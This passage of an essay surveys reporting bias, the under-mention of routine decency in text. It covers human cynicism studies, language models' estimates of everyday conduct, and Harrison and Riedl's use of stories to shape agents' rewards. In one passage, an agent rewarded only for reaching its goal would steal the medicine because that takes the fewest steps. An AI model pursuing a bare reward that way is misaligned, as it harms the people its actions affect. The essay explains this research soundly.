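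The experiment used claims stated in the story, but stories misrepresent routine decency mostly by leaving it out. The studies of short readings cannot show whether this omission misleads people. To test that, researchers would have to assign people to read many stories over months, then ask how often they expect a stranger to return a wallet.

### Reasons for mistrust that need no stories

People could become too pessimistic about strangers even if they never heard a story. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of other people and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Participants greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy, even when paid for accurate estimates. The researchers attribute this to lopsided feedback, since people find out when they have trusted the wrong person but not when they have refused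 to trust an honest one. Participants who heard what everyone would have done, including the people they had turned down, became less cynical.

Ruth, for example, might never ask a stranger on a train to watch her bag. If she asked and he stole it, she would remember him for years. Because she always takes it with her, she never finds out that most passengers would have watched it. She also has little reason to change her habit, since carrying a bag down the carriage is much less trouble than losing it. Psychologie Aktuell, reporting work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, describes the idea that people underestimate others to avoid serious mistakes ("better safe than sorry"). This idea explains her caution better than it explains her beliefs, because she could take the bag with her even if she thought nine passengers in ten were honest.

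Lopsided feedback can explain why people expect little of strangers who find a wallet, but not why they believe people were kinder in their own birth year. Bad news can help explain both, especially since people mostly exempt the friends and relatives they know first-hand and hear disproportionately about bad acts, as the phone study of everyday morality found. Fiction is the weakest explanation, because studies that separate it from the news either link it to a more hopeful outlook or find no link.

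### A reader without neighbours

Television's weak effects on people who also have daily lives are a poor guide to how stories would affect someone who has only stories. Suppose, as a simplification, that people estimate how often requests are fulfilled by taking a weighted average of the rates in life and in stories, which were 89 and 29 per cent in the earlier figures. Someone who gave stories a tenth of the weight would estimate 83 per cent, and someone who gave them a fifth would estimate 77, so a survey would find a gap of only six percentage points between them. A naive reader with only the stories would estimate 29 per cent.

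Human pessimism is a poor guide to the library reader in other ways. Part of it seems to come from having something to lose and from never seeing what an untrusted stranger would have done. Neither applies to a reader who has nothing to lose and never decides whom to trust. On the other hand, people who mistrust strangers have also long known particular people they think well of, while the library reader knows only characters, most of whom are in the story because something happened to them.

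Survey answers also show only part of what people believe. A woman who tells a pollster that you can't be too careful may still leave her coat on a café chair while she orders, and hand the cashier a banknote without wondering whether she will get her change. She is giving the pollster her opinion of people in general, but in the café she follows a script learned from hundreds of visits. A reader who adopted only her opinion would lack the knowledge that makes it fairly harmless for her.

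## Language models and story-trained agents

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or a missing one. A model trained only on text has no other source of information about people, so it is the closest real counterpart to the reader who knows people only through a library. The match is imperfect, because the text includes manuals, recipes and court judgments as well as stories, and because companies usually train a model further before releasing it as a chat assistant. But researchers can question a language model, unlike an imaginary reader.

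### Late and on time

Computer scientists ran into the problem while writing programs to collect general knowledge from text. The programs usually treated a statement as more likely to be true if it appeared in many places. This could lead to badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, a large database of common sense, at one point contained the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person from earlier times in the database was famous.

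In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used "reporting bias" to mean the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them. They illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, in which "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times.

Gordon and Van Durme compared mentions of lateness with mentions of punctuality, a form of routine decency. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Some of those phrases must refer to trains or to the time of day. But they also used a program that extracted statements about people from books, newspapers and blogs. It produced 31,168 statements that a person may be late and 14 that a person may be on time. The program discarded some kinds of statement, which probably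 distorted its figures further.

If people are on time nine times out of ten, the web counts and the odds formula imply that a late arrival is nearly 140 times as likely to be mentioned as a punctual one. If people are on time only half the time, it is about 15 times as likely. The counts are consistent with both rates, and Gordon and Van Durme say that a full account of the bias would need real-world frequencies.

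They trace the bias to Grice's maxim against saying too much and to people's wish to be interesting. "Won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners, and few people would mention an uncommon but unimportant scratch on somebody's arm. The bias therefore does not always favour bad news or unusual events. A supplier who rings at ten, as promised, does something both expected and minor, so there are two reasons to leave him out.

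Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking at what sentences presuppose. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people use money to buy things, though nobody would bother to say so. This is the same kind of clue as "He didn't even apologise", and it has the same weakness. Even in phrases that only identify something, they found many more mentions of planes that crashed than of planes that landed.

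### What models learned about bananas

A language model can do better than a count of mentions, because it can combine evidence from many contexts and treat something as likely even if no text states it. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested this in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three models from 2018 and 2019. They compared the models' predictions of what "the person" does with statistics on how often Americans do various things in a lifetime.

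The models estimated the frequency of some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, more accurately than word counts did, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. Overall they did worse than the word counts. On Shwartz and Choi's measure of the distance between two distributions, where zero is a perfect match, the word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08 and the other two models 3.77.

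They also had models continue very short stories, including one in which a man receives a parking ticket. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, wrote that he had to pay it, which is what usually happens. With the same settings, a small and a large version of GPT-2 both wrote that he was arrested. With other settings, the small version had him pay on the spot, so the arrest was more a tendency of these models than a fixed response.

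Colours are easier to check than actions, because nearly everyone knows what colour things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, paid people to rate how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers named a colour in 5.6 per cent of references to objects with one typical colour, but in 20.3 per cent of references to things like shirts and cars, which could be any colour. The language models' predictions followed the skewed colours in text more closely than the colours people reported. Models also trained on pictures did better, though not perfectly.

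People who depend on talk for information have similar trouble. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) mention research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals were consistent with the poor information about colour in what sighted people say.

Much larger models partly overcame the bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested models up to hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 on the same 521 objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). They asked each model to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that books mention most often gives the right answer 44 per cent of the time, and the small models had done no better. With five worked examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were right 82 and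 81 per cent of the time.

As models grew, their answers at first matched the word counts more closely, but beyond a certain size they moved away from the counts and closer to people's judgements. Liu and colleagues did not have the models' training text, and they acknowledge that the large models might have memorised longer passages giving the usual colour, or learned how writers use words like "most". In either case, models could learn the correct answer from text even though the most common phrase was wrong.

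### The nanny and the boy

Kauf and colleagues tested five language models' knowledge of what people do to each other by checking which sentence in a pair each model treated as more probable. Some pairs contrasted a possible event with an impossible one, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models favoured the possible event 93 to 98 per cent of the time.

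Other pairs contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. The models ranked the likely event higher in only 74 to 84 per cent of these pairs, while people's ratings did so in 95 per cent. Larger models did better, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people.

Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Hardly anybody writes about laptops buying teachers, so a model can learn from the absence of such sentences that laptops don't do this. But people do write about unlikely events, and disproportionately often. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the models' scores also depended heavily on how common the individual words were.

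Like a boy tutoring his nanny, a customer leaving without paying is possible, uncommon and worth mentioning. If the explanation is right, models learn from text what people cannot do better than they learn what people seldom do. All five models are small by current standards, so the result is better evidence that rare behavior is hard to learn from text than of what the best models of 2026 get wrong.

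### Why conduct is harder than colour

Large models' success at naming the colour of bananas may not carry over to estimating how honest people are. A model passes the colour test by naming the most common colour, but judging people's decency requires knowing how often they act well. A model that had learned only that most people repay small loans would answer the equivalent question correctly without having learned whether the share is 60 or 99 per cent.

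General statements about conduct are also ambiguous, unlike the statement that bananas are yellow, because they can describe either what people do or what they ought to do. A guide to manners may state that guests thank their hosts, although some don't. Text contains a great deal of this kind of advice, so a model could mistake the norm for the actual rate and overestimate how well people behave. Stories and news would push its estimate the other way. The two errors might partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

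Liu and colleagues could also treat people's judgements about bananas as the truth, because people have seen them. People have not seen what happens to most lost wallets, and they expect far fewer to be returned than are. A model that reproduced human opinion perfectly would therefore greatly underestimate how many wallets are returned.

### What models expect of people

A direct test would ask a model what share of lost wallets people return, or how many lies a typical adult tells in a day, and compare the answers with the measured rates. It would have to avoid well-known experiments such as the 40-country wallet study, which newspapers and textbooks have described so often that a model could give the right figure without being good at estimating conduct. Unpublished measurements, such as new recordings of families at dinner, would be safer. The recent studies described here are less direct.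 Some compare models with human opinion, and others look at how models behave.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares how language models and people rated a whistleblower's motives after reading the same story. The models broadly agreed with people. Both rated his motives as most competitive when he went to the press and his sense of duty as weakest when he kept silent. Four recent Claude models showed the same broad pattern.

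But when he reported the wrongdoing, all five models from the researchers' earlier study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated his sense of duty higher than people did, by 0.37 to 2.14 points on the scale. They also rated his wish to help others higher, and his selfishness and competitiveness lower.

This departs from human opinion, which may itself be too harsh. Zhao and Epley found that people underestimate how willing others are to help, so a somewhat kinder view of strangers could be more accurate. The whistleblower is an invented character, so there are no true motives to check the ratings against.

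The prisoner's dilemma gives firmer figures for how people behave. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner, and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Most models cooperated more than people did. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent when partners changed. The one clear underestimate was Phi's, at 28 per cent with a fixed partner. Its rate rose to 50 per cent with changing partners, while people's roughly halved.

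The models' insensitivity to changing partners may matter more than their generosity. People consistently treat those they will meet again better than those they won't, which may partly explain why people in the home recordings helped each other far more reliably than counter staff helped the owners of lost wallets. An observer who expected people to treat kin, colleagues and strangers alike would misjudge most of them.

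Models do respond to some of the circumstances that affect people. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) tested models and people in six scenarios involving behaviors such as helping, donating and cooperating. The models chose the generous option more often when social expectations were strong, and less often when it required a sacrifice. GPT-3.5 was more generous overall than the human participants, while GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 were about as generous. The study measured intentions, though, and people may be less generous in practice than they say they would be.

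In all these comparisons, the models err towards virtue, whereas GPT-2 had the man with the parking ticket go to jail. One plausible reason is the extra training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant. If so, a model's cooperation in a game may reflect how its makers want it to behave, and researchers who want to know what it has learned about people should ask it to estimate what people do instead of watching it play.

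### Retelling and writing

Models also pass stories on. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories that psychologists had already passed down chains of people. They asked it to shorten each story, then to shorten its own output twice more, and ran five of these chains per story.

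In one story, a young woman on a flight to Australia sits beside a man with a nasty cold and gets moved to business class. ChatGPT kept more of the bad luck than the good, as people had. The story also includes ambiguous details, such as a man "taking an old woman's bag", who could be carrying it for her or stealing it. Over the chain, these details mostly became negative. Carrying a bag for someone is the sort of small help that rarely gets into a story, and a reader who saw only the last version could read about a thief instead of a helper.

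Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model picked up these preferences from its training text, which human writers had already filtered. A single request for a shorter version is enough to produce most of the change, since most of it happened in the first summary. They tested one model with one prompt wording and note that other prompts might give different results.

If models increasingly rewrite text written by other models, even a slight preference could matter. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used similar chains to study this, because a bias too small to notice in one output may grow as the text passes from model to model.

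When language models write new stories, the bias seems to be the opposite. In 2024 Yufei Tian and colleagues reported that stories by language models were uniformly positive and had less tension than those by human writers. Less tension leaves more room for ordinary conduct, but a cheerful story can still consist entirely of triumphs and reunions, without anyone returning a borrowed ladder. Models have changed a good deal since those stories were written, so this is weaker evidence about current ones.

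### Paying people to write down the obvious

Instead of correcting the bias in existing text, researchers can commission text without it. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, wanted programs to understand and tell stories about everyday situations, which required scripts. Writing scripts by hand is slow. A simple model of restaurant behaviour had taken 87 rules, and a game about a school prom more than 5,000. Learning scripts from existing text was not promising either, because writers who assume their readers know a situation "may omit canonical events".

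Li and colleagues therefore hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them about 60 cents for each story about what typically happens in a given situation. The writers had to use simple sentences with one action in each. They produced 30 stories about going to a fast-food restaurant, averaging 7.6 steps, and 68 about taking a date to the cinema, averaging 11. In one of the restaurant stories, John drives to the restaurant, stands in line, orders food, waits for it, sits down and eats. This story is too ordinary to tell in conversation, but it describes what a computer needs to know about eating at a restaurant.

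A program then turned the stories into a script.

1. It grouped sentences that describe the same action, such as ordering food and ordering a burger. It compared their words and grammar, and also how far through the story they came, because people at a cinema may wait in line once for tickets and again for popcorn. Each group became an event.
2. For every pair of events, it counted how often one came before the other, and accepted an order only if it was confident that the order was no accident. If ten stories mention both paying and eating, and paying comes first in nine of them, the confidence is 0.998 out of a possible 1. If paying comes first in only six, it is 0.83. The researchers found that a threshold of about 0.7 worked well.
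3. It put back some of the orderings it had rejected, where doing so made the distances between events in the script more like those in the stories.

The finished fast-food script includes routine decencies such as waiting in line, paying and clearing away the rubbish, because nearly everyone who described the situation mentioned them. The program drops rare events. If an event shares only a single story with each of the others, the program's confidence in where it belongs is 0.5, which is below the threshold. The man pushing in front of Ruth would be dropped at the second step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that interesting stories are usually about departures from the norm, which their method has trouble capturing.

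To check the cinema script, the researchers asked 144 other people which of two events was likelier to come first. When the script put one event directly before another, people agreed with its order 70 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to about 90 per cent for pairs on which they largely agreed among themselves. This shows that the script captured a shared idea of a date at the cinema. Both the stories and the check came from people's ideas of such dates, not from observing real ones. Li and colleagues accurately describe the result as a model of how people "generally believe" that situations unfold.

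### Waiting in line at the pharmacy

Mark Riedl, who worked with Li on the scripts, and Brent Harrison later used stories to train agents, programs that choose actions in a real or simulated world. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that its designers assign to results. If the designers reward only the goal, the agent may reach it in ways they never intended. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) hypothesizes that a program able to understand stories could learn a culture's unstated values.

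A 2016 Georgia Tech press release about Quixote, Riedl and Harrison's system, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch a prescription as quickly as possible. Robbing the pharmacy is faster than queueing, but Quixote would reward the robot for waiting in line and paying.

Quixote starts from a script and lists the sequences of events that it allows. It arranges them as a tree that branches wherever the story could go more than one way. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for entering a building could walk in and out forever to collect more reward. The agent earns a reward for any action that takes the story to its next event and loses a point for any other action. In one version, the reward is ten points multiplied by the share of stories in which the event occurs, so a step that appears in half of the stories earns five.

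Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested this version in a simple simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home medicine, preferably a strong kind that required money and a prescription, but it could also steal what it needed. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong medicine would tend to steal it, because that takes the fewest actions.

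After 200,000 practice runs with rewards from the script, the agent went to the clinic, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong medicine and took it home. When the simulated clinic gave it no prescription, it also went to the doctor. If that failed too, it bought the weak medicine. It did not steal in any of these cases.

Harrison and Riedl had written this script by hand, however. It allowed 213 stories, none of which included theft. The experiment therefore shows that a script can make an agent behave honestly if honesty is in the script, but it is not evidence that a script learned from people's stories would contain honesty.

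The second experiment in *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used 60 accounts by paid writers of how they thought a bank robbery would go, with John as the robber and Sally as the cashier. When the researchers gave a reward only for reaching an ending, the police turned up at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded John's escape with the money, he emptied the till himself and left without dealing with anyone.

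With rewards from the stories, the characters acted out a robbery much as people imagine one. The quality depended on how well the program matched sentences in the stories to actions in the simulation. When it required very close matches, the police never appeared, because it found no match for them. When it accepted loose matches, it counted John showing Sally his gun as many different events, so he kept showing it to her.

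The same method rewards queueing in one setting and armed robbery in another. It teaches an agent what usually comes next in a certain kind of story, so somebody has to decide which stories the agent should follow. According to the press release, Quixote learns to act like the protagonist instead of the antagonist, but in the bank robbery the protagonist is John, the robber. Harold Shambaugh is also the protagonist of his own story, and he shoved a man who had come to complain. Riedl called the technique a primitive first step towards moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

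The people who wrote the robbery stories probably relied on films and news reports, because very few people have been in a bank during a robbery, whereas most have eaten in a fast-food restaurant. Commissioned accounts avoid the bias towards tellable events only when the writers know the situation at first hand.

### Goofus and Gallant

Some stories do describe small decencies outright, because their readers are still learning them. In *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, two boys face the same situation, and Goofus behaves badly while Gallant behaves well, often in matters as small as sharing or taking turns. In 2019 a group that included Riedl and Harrison trained language models on the strip to classify descriptions of conduct as acceptable or unacceptable.

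The strip suits this purpose because each pair keeps the situation the same and changes only the conduct. A program that learned from adult fiction would have to infer which characters the author approved of. But the strip always shows one good act for every bad one. A learner that took this ratio literally would conclude that half of all children snatch the last biscuit, even if hardly any do.

### Typical conduct and actual conduct

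Commissioning stories almost completely removes one distortion, the preference for interesting events. A writer paid 60 cents to describe a meal doesn't need to find settling the bill interesting, and has no listener to bore. The writer instead includes what they think is typical. This does little harm in the case of paying at restaurants, since people know the script well and most customers follow it.

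It does much more harm where people's conduct is divided. Staff in the 40-country experiment wrote to the owners of 40 per cent of the wallets that held no money. If a hundred people each wrote an account of what typically happens to such a wallet, it would be kept in every account if they all believed that staff usually don't bother, and returned in every account if they all thought of what staff ought to do. Real writers would disagree to some extent, but the split in their stories would reflect their differences of opinion and would match the 40 per cent only by luck.

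People are not very good at predicting what others will do, even when they try. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of programs that encourage healthier habits, human raters and language models predicted people's behaviour from descriptions of them. The models did about as well as the raters, but the predictions of both differed from what real people had done. The researchers attributed this to the gap between imagining behaviour and acting. Some raters said they needed to know more about the people described. Asking a model for typical accounts instead of paying human writers would therefore save money but not remove the error.

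A better instruction would ask about a particular occasion that the writer did not choose, such as "What happened the last time you lent somebody something?" The writer then can't pick the most interesting loan or the most typical one, and enough answers would show roughly what share of loans were returned. The phone study of everyday morality worked on this principle. Writers might still forget or flatter themselves, but these biases are easier to check than novelists' choices.

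Adding such accounts to a model's training text could change what it expects of people. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which researchers trained models further on four descriptions of the people who use AI, each giving users a different main purpose. They found that the descriptions shape how far a model trusts and cooperates. They also asked the models to estimate what share of users had each motive in 13 contexts, which separates a belief about what people are mostly like from a belief about how many are like that.

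The same questions would suit a test with accounts of ordinary conduct, and the mixture of accounts would matter as much as their number. Recent models already judge an invented whistleblower more kindly than people do, and many cooperate with changing partners far more readily than people do. Adding thousands of stories in which everyone pays, arrives on time and returns what they borrow would teach a model much about what ordinary decency involves, but it could also worsen the model's estimate of how often people behave that way.
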